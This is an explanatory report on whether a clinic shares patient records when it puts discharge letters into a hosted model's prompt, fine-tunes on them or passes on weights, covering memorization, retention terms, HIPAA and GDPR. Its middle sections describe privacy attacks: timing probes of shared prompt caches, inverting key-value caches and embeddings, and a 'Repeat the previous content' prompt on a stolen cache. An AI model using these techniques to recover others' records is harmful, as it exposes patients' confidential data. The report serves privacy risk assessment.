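# Does putting records into an AI model's context, fine-tuning or weights count as sharing them?

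## What happens to a record in a prompt, in fine-tuning and in weights

A large language model is a program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Many organisations now use these models on their records, meaning documents or data entries about an identifiable person or client that the holder must keep confidential or handle under privacy law. Someone can paste a record into a prompt, which is the text a user gives the model with a request. An engineer can include the record in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of documents. After a model has been trained on the record, the organisation can also pass on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does.

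Suppose a clinic has 10,000 discharge letters. A doctor pastes one into a model hosted by an outside company and asks for a summary. Later, the clinic fine-tunes a model on all 10,000 letters to draft new ones in the clinic's style. Finally, it gives the fine-tuned weights to a partner hospital. At which of these steps, if any, did the clinic share its patients' records?

The word "sharing" combines the questions of who gains access to a record and who still has it afterwards in any form from which someone could recover it. These questions can have different answers. A hosting company that deletes a pasted letter straight after answering had access to it but kept nothing. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own machines gives no outsider access, but it may have created a second store of patient information in a file that looks nothing like a patient file. A partner who receives that file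 may then be able to read parts of letters that nobody sent them.

### How a model processes a letter

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with an ID number. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. A discharge letter of 1,500 tokens therefore has about 1,100 words. The clinic's whole collection comes to 15 million tokens.

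*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a contractor's report for the European Data Protection Board that does not state the Board's official position, describes the next steps. The model turns each ID into a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning and position. An operation called attention then relates each token to the others, so the model represents "discharge" differently near "ward" than near "wound". The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. This process is called inference, and the text the model works from during one request is its context.

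Inference leaves the weights as they were. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked at why a context can nevertheless make a model behave as if it had just learned something. They proved that, inside one block of the network, processing a token x together with a context C gives exactly the same output as processing x alone with slightly different weights. If W is the weight matrix that follows the attention step and A is the output of that step, the smallest change to W that does the job is

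ΔW = W · (A(C,x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The prompt still does not alter the model, because the computer never calculates ΔW or writes it anywhere. The formula describes a different computation that would have given the same answer, and because it contains x, the equivalent change is a new one for every token. The letter affects the output for as long as its text, or numbers worked out from it, stay in the machine's memory. When a chatbot appears to remember last week's letter, the software around the model has usually put the old text back into the context.

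That software can keep a pasted letter in logs and caches after the request is finished. The same is true of letters added through retrieval-augmented generation, a common alternative to fine-tuning in which a program searches the clinic's own database and automatically adds the relevant letters to the prompt. The letters stay in the database, but a copy of each one the search finds goes wherever the prompt goes.

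### What training does to the weights

Training uses the same next-token calculation, then adjusts the weights. The model predicts each token of a training text, and a loss function measures how far the prediction was from the real token. A second calculation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and an optimisation algorithm shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats thousands or millions of times. Fine-tuning repeats it again with the clinic's letters as the training text.

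The usual loss can be measured in bits. If the model gave the right token a probability of one in eight, the loss is three bits. The loss on a random four-digit number is about 13 bits when the model can only guess. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the loss on the four-digit ward code in a particular letter is only one bit. The code follows no pattern the model could have worked out, so the other 12 bits must now be in the weights. But any model trained on enough medical text will predict "twice daily" after the name of a drug without having been trained on this patient's letter.

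*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) divides what a model holds about a text into generalization, which is knowledge of what such texts are generally like, and unintended memorization, which is information about that particular text. Only memorization can reveal a particular patient's information. Extraction means making the model output training text that the person asking did not supply.

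Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA, the most common shortcut, freezes them and trains two small matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W it adapts. The model then uses W plus a scaled product BA in place of W. These small matrices make up an adapter, a file much smaller than the model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, note that people publish adapters on model hubs and exchange them with others who have the same base model, and that the data used to train them include clinical notes. If the clinic trained an adapter, the file it gives the partner hospital contains only what fine-tuning on the letters added.

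### Why most text does not come back, and some does

Most training text is not recoverable word for word. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a 41-billion-token collection of European Portuguese web text and a test of a model trained on it. When the model was given the first half of a document from the collection, its continuation matched the real second half for six consecutive words or fewer in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about privacy, because six words are enough for a name and a diagnosis. The test also took only the model's likeliest continuation, and the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding that randomised sampling nearly doubles the risk of leakage.

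Lack of room explains much of the result. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, where there is nothing to generalize from, and found that GPT-style models hold about 3.6 bits per weight. They mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits each, those weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, against roughly 7 terabytes of text. That works out at about three bits for every stretch of text as long as a discharge letter. (The measured models had at most 1.5 billion weights, so the figure for 8 billion is an extrapolation.)

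This is no reassurance for the clinic, because its collection is a million times smaller. If it fine-tunes all the weights of the same 8-billion-weight model, the ceiling is nearly 3 million bits per letter, about sixty times the size of a letter's plain text. A small adapter can hold much less. Tan and colleagues found that adapters hold 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, and one of theirs, with 1.15 million weights, held 2.0. An adapter of that size trained on 10,000 letters could hold about 230 bits per letter. That is too little for a full letter, but enough for a date of birth (around 15 bits) and a ten-digit patient number (around 33).

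These figures are upper limits, measured by training on random data until the weights were full. An ordinary fine-tuning run uses only part of that capacity, but it can still store secrets. When Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training examples for an ordinary task, standard supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts instead of showing it the right answer, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secret by chance.

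Which texts a model memorizes depends heavily on repetition. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hubble* by training models from scratch and inserting chosen passages, biographies and chats between 0 and 256 times each. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole training set, so a text repeated the same number of times was memorized less strongly among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Larger models memorized texts after fewer copies. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorized by the end, while texts confined to the last quarter were memorized better than texts spread evenly throughout.

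Fine-tuning on the clinic's letters makes memorization more likely, both because the set is small and because it comes last. *Hubble* covers training from scratch, so applying its findings to fine-tuning is an inference, though a natural one. Fine-tuning also usually goes over the same documents several times, and a patient with five admissions has five letters with the same name and date of birth.

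The risk also depends on what the person asking already knows, so a relative or an employer poses a different risk from a stranger. In *Hubble*, someone who had the rest of a biography could pick the missing detail from a list of candidates with close to 100% accuracy once the biography had appeared 16 times in the smaller training set. Accuracy dropped significantly when they had only the person's name.

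Developers can make a model less likely to repeat its training data word for word. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the Apertus family of open models, trained with a measure against such recall, showed no memorization of test passages that appeared up to 128 times in their training data. Even then, a model can reveal a diagnosis in other words.

The study of medical records closest to clinical practice is *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), in which Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 real inpatient records and recovered 3,192 items of protected health information, such as names and dates. Much of what such models repeat is harmless, such as the template phrase "please see your GP within two weeks". *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) therefore counts text that reveals a patient separately from text that appears in many patients'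 notes.

### When a prompt becomes weights

Newer methods blur the distinction between a prompt, which leaves the weights alone, and training, which changes them. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network that converts a document into an adapter in under a second, with no training run for that document. They hid a four-digit number in a long text, turned the text into an adapter, and then asked the model for the number with only that question in the prompt. The model gave the right number almost every time for texts up to about 40,000 tokens. They suggest using the method for private documents.

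That experiment used a model with about 2 billion weights. By October 2026, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, had done the same with a model of 284 billion weights, using documents of up to 4,096 tokens, which is longer than the clinic's letters. When given the correct preceding text at every step, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without it. This shows that a good deal of the document is in the adapter, but not that the model could recite a letter unaided.

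For a record holder, the name of the technique matters less than whether it leaves behind a file containing information from the record. A service could take in a letter through what looks like an ordinary prompt box and still store an adapter made from it.

### Use, disclosure and retention

This report distinguishes between use, disclosure and retention. Use is what the holder does with a record for its own purposes. Disclosure is giving someone outside the holder access to it. Retention is keeping the record, or something from which a person could recover it, after the task is done. Statutes have their own wording for each.

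Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds two roles. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The clinic is the controller of its letters. Whether an outside company is only its processor depends on what the company does with the letters.

### Where the model runs

The same act can have quite different consequences in different arrangements, and four of them cover most cases.

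The clinic can download a model with open weights, meaning weights that the developer has made public, and run it on its own computers. The letters then never leave the building. Barberá notes that the original developer often has no access to the data in such a set-up. If the clinic instead rents computers from a cloud company, that company may be a processor.

The clinic can instead use a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers, under a business contract. The clinic then sends the letter to the provider, which sends back the answer. Barberá treats the provider as a processor when it acts strictly on the customer's instructions, but questions how often it does so, because providers own the model and often use data for their own purposes; joint control may describe the relationship better. If the clinic fine-tunes through such a service, the provider receives all 10,000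 letters and typically also holds the resulting weights, which the clinic can query but not download.

A public chatbot is different, even when the same company runs it. A doctor who pastes a letter into a personal account does so on consumer terms, and the clinic may have no agreement with the provider. Providers may log what users type and may add it to later training data, often after filtering. A provider that trains on the letter is a controller, because it has decided on that purpose itself.

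In the last arrangement, the clinic gives the weights themselves to one partner or publishes them. It can do this only if it started from an open-weight model or built its own. A provider that only answers queries can filter the output, limit the number of requests or close an account. Someone with a copy of the weights can query the model as often as they like, remove its safeguards and train it further, and the clinic cannot recall the copy.

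### The questions to settle

Any of the clinic's three acts raises the same five questions. They are best taken in order, since each answer narrows the next.

1. Who receives the record? The recipient may get the text itself, or only weights that a training run on it has changed.
2. What does each recipient keep? A log entry, a fine-tuned model and an adapter file all count.
3. Can anyone recover the record from what remains? For a log the answer is obvious. For weights it takes tests, and a test that finds nothing may simply have been too weak.
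4. What is the act in law? The same paste could be a permitted use under one statute and a disclosure under another.
5. Can the holder undo it? A provider can delete a log. Weights have no entry for a particular patient that anyone could look up and erase.

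## What a provider keeps after answering a prompt

When the clinic pastes one letter into a hosted model, seemingly the smallest of its three acts, the provider's computers copy the letter and calculate other data from it to produce a summary. The model's weights do not change, but the copies and calculated data can last anywhere from a few seconds to several years.

### Transmission and working memory

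The clinic's software encrypts the letter before sending it. OpenAI encrypts business customers' content in transit and at rest, including on the way to its own service providers, so someone tapping the connection couldn't read it. But the provider has to decrypt the letter, and more than one company may be involved. For requests to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt the traffic inside the chosen region.

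From then on the computers hold the letter in readable form. Homomorphic encryption lets computers calculate on encrypted data, but Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, judged it far too slow for serving language models.

In each layer of the network, attention turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The keys determine how much each earlier token matters to a later one, and the values carry the information that passes between them. The model uses the keys and values of all 1,500 tokens in the letter to generate each new word of the summary, so the software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recalculating them.

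Its size follows from the model's design. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, and each head produces a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number:

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache for a 1,500-token letter takes up 491,520,000 bytes, or about 0.49 GB. The letter as plain text takes up about 6 kilobytes, so the cache is some 80,000 times larger. Encrypting, moving or recalculating a cache of that size takes a lot of computing resources.

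### Prompt caches

The software could discard the cache once the summary is finished, but providers often keep it for a while because the next request may begin with the same text. The doctor may ask a second question about the letter, or a colleague may use the same long set of instructions with a different letter. The software can then reuse the stored numbers for the matching text, which makes the answer faster and cheaper. Fahey (2026) notes in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI discounts cached input by 90% for its GPT-5 models.

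In November 2026 OpenAI stored these keys and values in encrypted form on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company holds its shorter-lived cache and some cryptographic hashes in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires. Anthropic also counts this as zero retention.

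A cache that several customers share can leak information. The software reuses stored numbers only if the new prompt matches the old one from the first token onwards, and a match makes the answer start sooner. A customer who sends a guessed prompt and times the response can therefore tell whether somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these partly matching prompts with 250 for completely new ones. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that produces search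 indexes. Its chat model, GPT-4o mini, shared a cache only within one customer's organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results.

Fahey ran a similar test in late 2025. He found no cache sharing between accounts when he called OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, but he did find it when he went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter used its own credentials for everybody's requests, so its users appeared to each provider as a single organisation. At Groq, every probe from a second OpenRouter user hit the first user's cache, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. Users who supplied their own provider credentials through OpenRouter did not share a cache.

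If a clinic buys its AI features from a software supplier that sends fifty clinics' letters through one account, the AI provider may isolate those clinics from its other customers but not from each other.

It is hard to say how much an attacker could learn this way. Luo and colleagues note that common serving software stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker has to guess a whole block at once, which is infeasible for unknown text. Discharge letters are more predictable because they start with the same template, followed by a name and a date of birth. Someone with the template and a list of patients could test each patient in turn. Neither audit tried this, since both used random text.

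### Whether the cache is still the letter

Recent work suggests that someone could usually recover the letter from half a gigabyte of keys and values, even though nobody can see a diagnosis by looking at them.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the network holds for each token between layers and uses to calculate the keys and values. The network's output varies smoothly with its weights, so the weight settings at which two given prompts produce the same state form a set with zero volume. Random initial weights fall in that set with probability zero, and ordinary training does not move them into it. The researchers also compared the states of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no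 matches.

This means that the states identify only one text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computing that text efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the text one token at a time. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so their program tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed numbers, then keeps that token and moves to the second position. The program recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, a small older model, in 28 seconds on average. For a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, prompts of ten tokens took about nine minutes. If the time per token stayed the same, a whole discharge letter would take about a day on one graphics processor.

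The method needs the model's weights and the states at every position in the letter. Luo and colleagues attacked the key-value cache itself under similar conditions. They also guessed one token at a time, ran each guess through their own copy of the model and looked for the guess whose keys and values stood out as closest to the stolen ones. In tests on 1,000 real chat messages and models of up to 8 billion weights, the tuned version of this attack recovered the text almost perfectly using the cache from only one layer.

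The attack failed completely when the attacker used a different model's weights. An attacker who had only the public base version of a fine-tuned model did well on the first layer's cache but badly on the middle layer's. An outsider who steals a cache from a proprietary model would therefore struggle, but the provider and its staff have the weights, and anyone can download those of an open model. Luo and colleagues also tried a much cruder attack, in which they added the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to a stolen cache and let the model continue. This produced a rougher version of the text.

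Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing such states is handling the user's own words and should have the same data-protection obligations for them as for the prompt. That seems right about what the numbers contain, but the risk of someone reading them also depends on how they are stored and for how long. An encrypted cache that expires after 24 hours exposes the patient much less than a readable log kept for a month, even though both hold the same letter. Whether either legally counts as a disclosure is a separate question.

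### Confidential computing

Some cloud services offer confidential computing, in which a model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. This prevents the cloud company's administrators, and anyone who has broken into the host machine, from reading the letter while it stays inside the protected area.

Luo and colleagues explain that fast services often move the key-value cache out to ordinary memory or storage because of its size, usually without encryption. The cloud company then has the cache without breaking into anything. They propose KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and shuffles the order of the tokens anew for every block. It left the model's accuracy intact and mostly added less than 1% to the response time. OpenAI says it encrypts stored caches, which suggests that unprotected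 storage is no longer universal.

A protected area also doesn't control what the software inside it writes to a log, or protect the summary once it leaves. Other programs on the same machine may also be a risk. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack on models running on a user's own computer, in which a program with no special privileges watched patterns of hardware activity and timing. The text reconstructed from those patterns was on average 98.7% similar to the real input. So running the model in-house doesn't guarantee that records stay private if the clinic's server also runs software that nobody has checked.

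### Search indexes

A clinic that uses retrieval creates another derived form of its letters. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search software compares the question's embedding with those in the index and fetches the closest passages. Some clinics may send only the embeddings to an outside database company and keep the text themselves, assuming that nobody can turn the numbers back into words.

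Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested whether a text could be recovered from its embedding. They trained one model to guess the text and a second to correct the guess. After each correction, the program compared the new guess's embedding with the target. In the best case, this recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

With one OpenAI embedding model, the method exactly recovered 61% of 32-token texts but only 8% of texts averaging 81 tokens. On hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names in place of real ones, it recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' and staff's full names. The 89% figure is more worrying for a record holder, because a slightly garbled note with the correct name is still a privacy breach.

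Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, repeated the attack in November 2026 on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related texts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. The health texts were requests people had typed to chatbots, not clinical notes, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. Training the attack took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, which a determined thief could easily manage.

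Nobody in these studies recovered a 1,500-token letter from a single embedding. But search software commonly splits documents into passages and calculates an embedding for each, and short passages are easier to reconstruct. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings makes reconstruction harder. In the 2023 experiments, one noise setting cut the quality score of the reconstructed text to 13% of its original value and lowered search accuracy by only about 2%, although the researchers tested this only against their own reconstruction method.

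Often no attack is needed to recover the text, because the index keeps the passage itself next to its embedding so that the software can paste it into a prompt. If the clinic uploads its letters to OpenAI's hosted index, they stay there until the clinic deletes them.

### Logs and the people who can read them

Providers keep caches and indexes to run the service, and logs to review past activity. If the doctor used a chat window, the letter and the summary are saved in the chat history. By default, OpenAI also keeps separate abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include the prompt, the response and the results of automated checks on them.

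A provider keeps past requests because some misuse is invisible in a single one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. A program can spot the pattern only if it has the earlier requests.

Software does most of the reading of retained conversations. Anthropic states that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under this policy, that a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI staff also review conversations that its software flags. *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI may contact the police if reviewers see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI disclosed data from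 more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

Discharge letters from psychiatric wards and emergency departments routinely describe overdoses, weapons and threats. If the filtering software flags a letter, Anthropic may keep the input and output for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

### What the providers promise in writing

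Retention terms depend on the type of account, the model and the feature. The table shows the terms at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. It uses Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for Anthropic's consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* for its business accounts, and Axios's *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) for OpenAI's consumer accounts.

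| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | No zero-retention option on Free, Go, Plus or Pro | No zero-retention option; deleted chats leave back-end storage within 30 days, with separate terms for users who allow training |
| Business, through the programming interface | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days; one main interface, Responses, also stores each response for at least 30 days by default | Deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days; keeps them for at least 30 days on its most capable models |
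| Business with zero retention | By approval only; no prompts or responses in monitoring logs; encrypted prompt cache for up to 24 hours | By request; nothing in storage once the answer is sent; generally unavailable for the most capable models |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |

Anthropic's pages are not quite consistent about ordinary business use. Anthropic states on one page that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, and on another that it deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. A clinic should plan for 30 days unless its contract is clearer.

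"Zero retention" applies only to particular features, and a customer can use one it doesn't cover without noticing. If the clinic sends all 10,000 letters to Anthropic as one batch job, the company keeps the batch for 29 days. A developer who wants the answer as a filled-in form has to send a template for it. Anthropic caches the template for up to 24 hours after its last use, without the protection it gives to prompts. It therefore tells customers to keep patient information out of the template, including the lists of permitted values, where a developer might easily put the names of everyone on a ward. OpenAI makes an exception to zero retention for images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

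What is kept also depends on how the customer reaches the model. Customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, for example, have Amazon as their data processor, and Amazon's retention terms apply.

These terms changed three times in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who previously had zero retention, and it applied the same rule to later models in both families. On August 19, OpenAI responded with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed Private Safety Processing. This system keeps prompts and responses on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks run over them, and OpenAI receives only the type of problem found. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*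 announced a similar option that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account. Until that option is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models.

Both designs keep the provider's staff away from the letter, but a copy still exists in the clinic's own storage, where the clinic has to secure it and eventually delete it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice.

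### When a court overrides a deletion promise

All these terms make an exception for legal requirements, and a 2025 copyright case showed how broad that exception can be. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training on its articles. The newspaper and other news organisations suspected that chats users had deleted might contain a disproportionate share of the evidence. On May 13, 2025, US magistrate judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted.

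The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the court order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying business customers, which OpenAI had previously deleted after 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments. According to the news report *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, district judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, noting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

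The broad duty ended on September 26, 2025, under a deal between the parties that Wang approved on October 9. MLex, in *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), reports two exceptions. OpenAI had to keep preserving what it had already saved, apart from data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it had to preserve the outputs of certain accounts the parties had agreed on. OpenAI stated in an October 22 update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding that the company keep a set of user data from April to September 2025.

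Suppose a doctor in Boston pasted a discharge letter into a personal ChatGPT account in June 2025, got back a summary that included the diagnosis, and deleted the chat the same evening. OpenAI would have had to keep the summary because the court order covered outputs, even though neither the clinic nor the patient was involved in the lawsuit. The strongest practical argument for zero retention over a promise to delete after 30 days is that a court can't order a provider to preserve data it no longer has.

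### Colleagues and outside tools

People other than the provider, including clinic staff, may be able to see what is in a context. Gu and colleagues noted that even a cache shared only within one organisation carries a slight risk if some members, such as the chief executive, have information that others should not see. Search indexes create the same problem on a larger scale. If the clinic indexes all 10,000 letters and lets every employee use the assistant, a receptionist's question about appointments could pull in a psychiatric letter that the patient-record system would not let the receptionist open. The assistant will keep such letters out of the context only if its search software checks the employee's permissions first.

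A provider can also keep records of staff use far longer than the chats themselves. Anthropic offers business customers a compliance service that records staff activity and stores it for six years. It also keeps transcripts of sessions that run on employees' own machines, in tools such as Claude Code, for six years unless the customer sets another period or has zero retention for those sessions.

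People outside the clinic may also receive patient data, because many assistants now work as agents, which can call other programs while handling a request. An agent might send the patient's drug list to an interaction checker or search the web for a rare condition. Whoever runs that tool receives whatever the agent puts in the query, and the provider's retention terms do not cover that data. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that data sent to outside services falls under those services' own policies. Fetching a web page can also disclose information, since an agent can put search terms into the address and the site's owner may log it. OpenAI's agreement for US health data does not cover live web search. It can cover a version that searches only pages OpenAI has already stored, if the clinic also has zero retention.

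## When privacy law treats a prompt as a disclosure

An outside company that runs the model holds the clinic's letter in readable form for at least a few seconds, and often keeps some data for longer. Under most privacy statutes, giving the company the letter is a disclosure, but it is often lawful if the clinic signed the right contract first.

### HIPAA and the line around the entity

The main US rules on health records come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). They apply to health plans, the clearinghouses that reformat billing data, and any doctor or hospital that sends health information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. They may not apply to small clinics that never bill electronically.

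The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) defines disclosure as the "release, transfer, provision of access to, or divulging in any manner" of information outside the entity that holds it. Use happens within the entity and includes "sharing" and "analysis". So under HIPAA, staff who pass a letter among themselves are using it, and so is a clinic that processes the letter with an open-weight model on its own computers. The clinic needs no contract with anyone to do that.

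A letter sent to a hosted model has left the entity. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, a law firm's guide, reaches this conclusion even for a routine chart note. The AI company then becomes a business associate, HIPAA's term for an outsider that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on a clinic's behalf. The clinic may send it letters only under a business associate agreement.

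The regulations set much of that agreement's content. According to Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the outside company must promise to apply appropriate safeguards and not to use or pass on the information except as the contract or the law allows. The contract may also let the company use the information for its own "proper management and administration". A clinic should ask an AI provider what it thinks that phrase covers, since the provider could claim that it includes abuse monitoring or even product improvement.

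When a doctor pastes a letter into a personal chatbot account, no such agreement covers the disclosure. It still counts as the clinic's disclosure, because HIPAA treats everyone working under a clinic's direct control as part of its workforce. It can also break the AI company's rules. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), for example, bars customers without an agreement from using its services with protected health information.

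If the clinic buys its AI feature from a software supplier that forwards letters to a model provider, the supplier is a business associate, and so is the provider, as the supplier's subcontractor. The clinic signs a business associate agreement with the supplier, and the supplier has to sign one with the provider.

### When the host cannot read the letter

HIPAA applies even to companies that hold records they can't read. In its guidance on cloud services, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says that a host storing only encrypted records, without the key, is still a business associate, "even if the entity cannot actually view" the information. HHS reasons that encryption protects confidentiality but doesn't stop malware from corrupting the records or keep them available in an emergency, and that someone has to be responsible for those things as well.

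The customer and the host can divide the security work. If only the customer controls who may read the records, for example, the customer can handle user authentication for both. But the host still has to protect its own administrative tools, and it may not lock the customer out of the records.

A provider that deletes everything once it has answered a prompt seems to have a weak case for HIPAA's conduit exception, under which a mere carrier such as the postal service is not a business associate. HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit”* (a CSP is a cloud service provider) limits the exception to companies that only transmit information and store it temporarily as part of the transmission. A provider with a zero-retention agreement does have only brief access to the records, which is the feature HHS stresses in conduits, but it also processes them and returns new text. HHS lists processing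 alongside storage as something that makes a cloud company a business associate. It does not rule on zero-retention inference in this guidance.

Hosting health records without an agreement breaks the rules even if nothing leaks. HHS's *What if a HIPAA covered entity (or business associate) uses a CSP* mentions a settlement with an organisation that had stored the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server with no agreement in place. The host has obligations too, even without an agreement. If it did not know that it held health records, it has a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known. It can do this by complying with the rules, returning the records securely or, if the customer agrees, destroying them. An AI company would find it hard to claim ignorance once its reviewers had opened a flagged discharge letter.

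A clinic can avoid all this by removing identifying details first, because properly de-identified text is not protected health information under HIPAA. The clinic can either remove eighteen specified kinds of identifier, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining text could still identify the patient, or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The eighteen include names and record numbers, but also dates of admission and discharge, which doctors may well leave in a discharge letter.

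HHS amended the Privacy Rule in November 2026, almost six years after proposing the changes (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps, online fee schedules and sharing with social care. The definitions quoted above come from the October 2020 edition, so a clinic drafting a contract now should check them against the amended text.

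### The GDPR and the recipient who is not a third party

For a clinic in the European Union, whether something counts as disclosure matters less, because the GDPR applies to every operation on personal data. Article 4 lists "disclosure by transmission, dissemination or otherwise making available" as one form of processing, alongside storage and use. Summarising a letter on the clinic's own server is also processing, so the clinic needs a legal basis for it and, because the letter concerns health, one of the special grounds in Article 9.

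What does depend on the deployment is the status of whoever receives the letter. The GDPR has two terms for outsiders, and they overlap:

- A recipient is anyone to whom the holder discloses personal data, "whether a third party or not".
- A third party is anyone other than the patient, the controller, the processor, and people authorised to handle the data under the direct authority of either.

An AI company that acts only as the clinic's processor is therefore a recipient but not a third party. The clinic has disclosed the letter to the company, and must mention the company, at least by category, when telling patients who receives their data. A patient who asks can usually get the company's name, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case against the Austrian postal service. But the clinic doesn't need the separate legal basis that disclosure to a third party would require, because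 the company is carrying out the clinic's own processing.

This treatment depends on a contract that meets Article 28. The contract must require the processor to follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, use other companies only with the clinic's authorisation, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. A processor that starts deciding for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use.

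A provider that monitors prompts for abuse to enforce its own usage policy is pursuing its own purpose, even if the clinic agreed to the monitoring in the contract. If that makes the provider a controller for the monitoring copy, it is also a third party for that copy, and the clinic needs its own justification for giving it health data for monitoring. Barberá's doubts about whether providers act only on instructions apply fully here. Some providers' contracts treat monitoring as part of the service, but it isn't clear that a regulator would accept this.

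Sending the letter abroad adds further conditions. A clinic may transfer personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, the parties use a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, or one of a few narrow exceptions applies. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so the clinic has to check that the provider is listed. Choosing a European server helps but may not be enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, also counts remote access from outside the area as a transfer, for instance by a support engineer.

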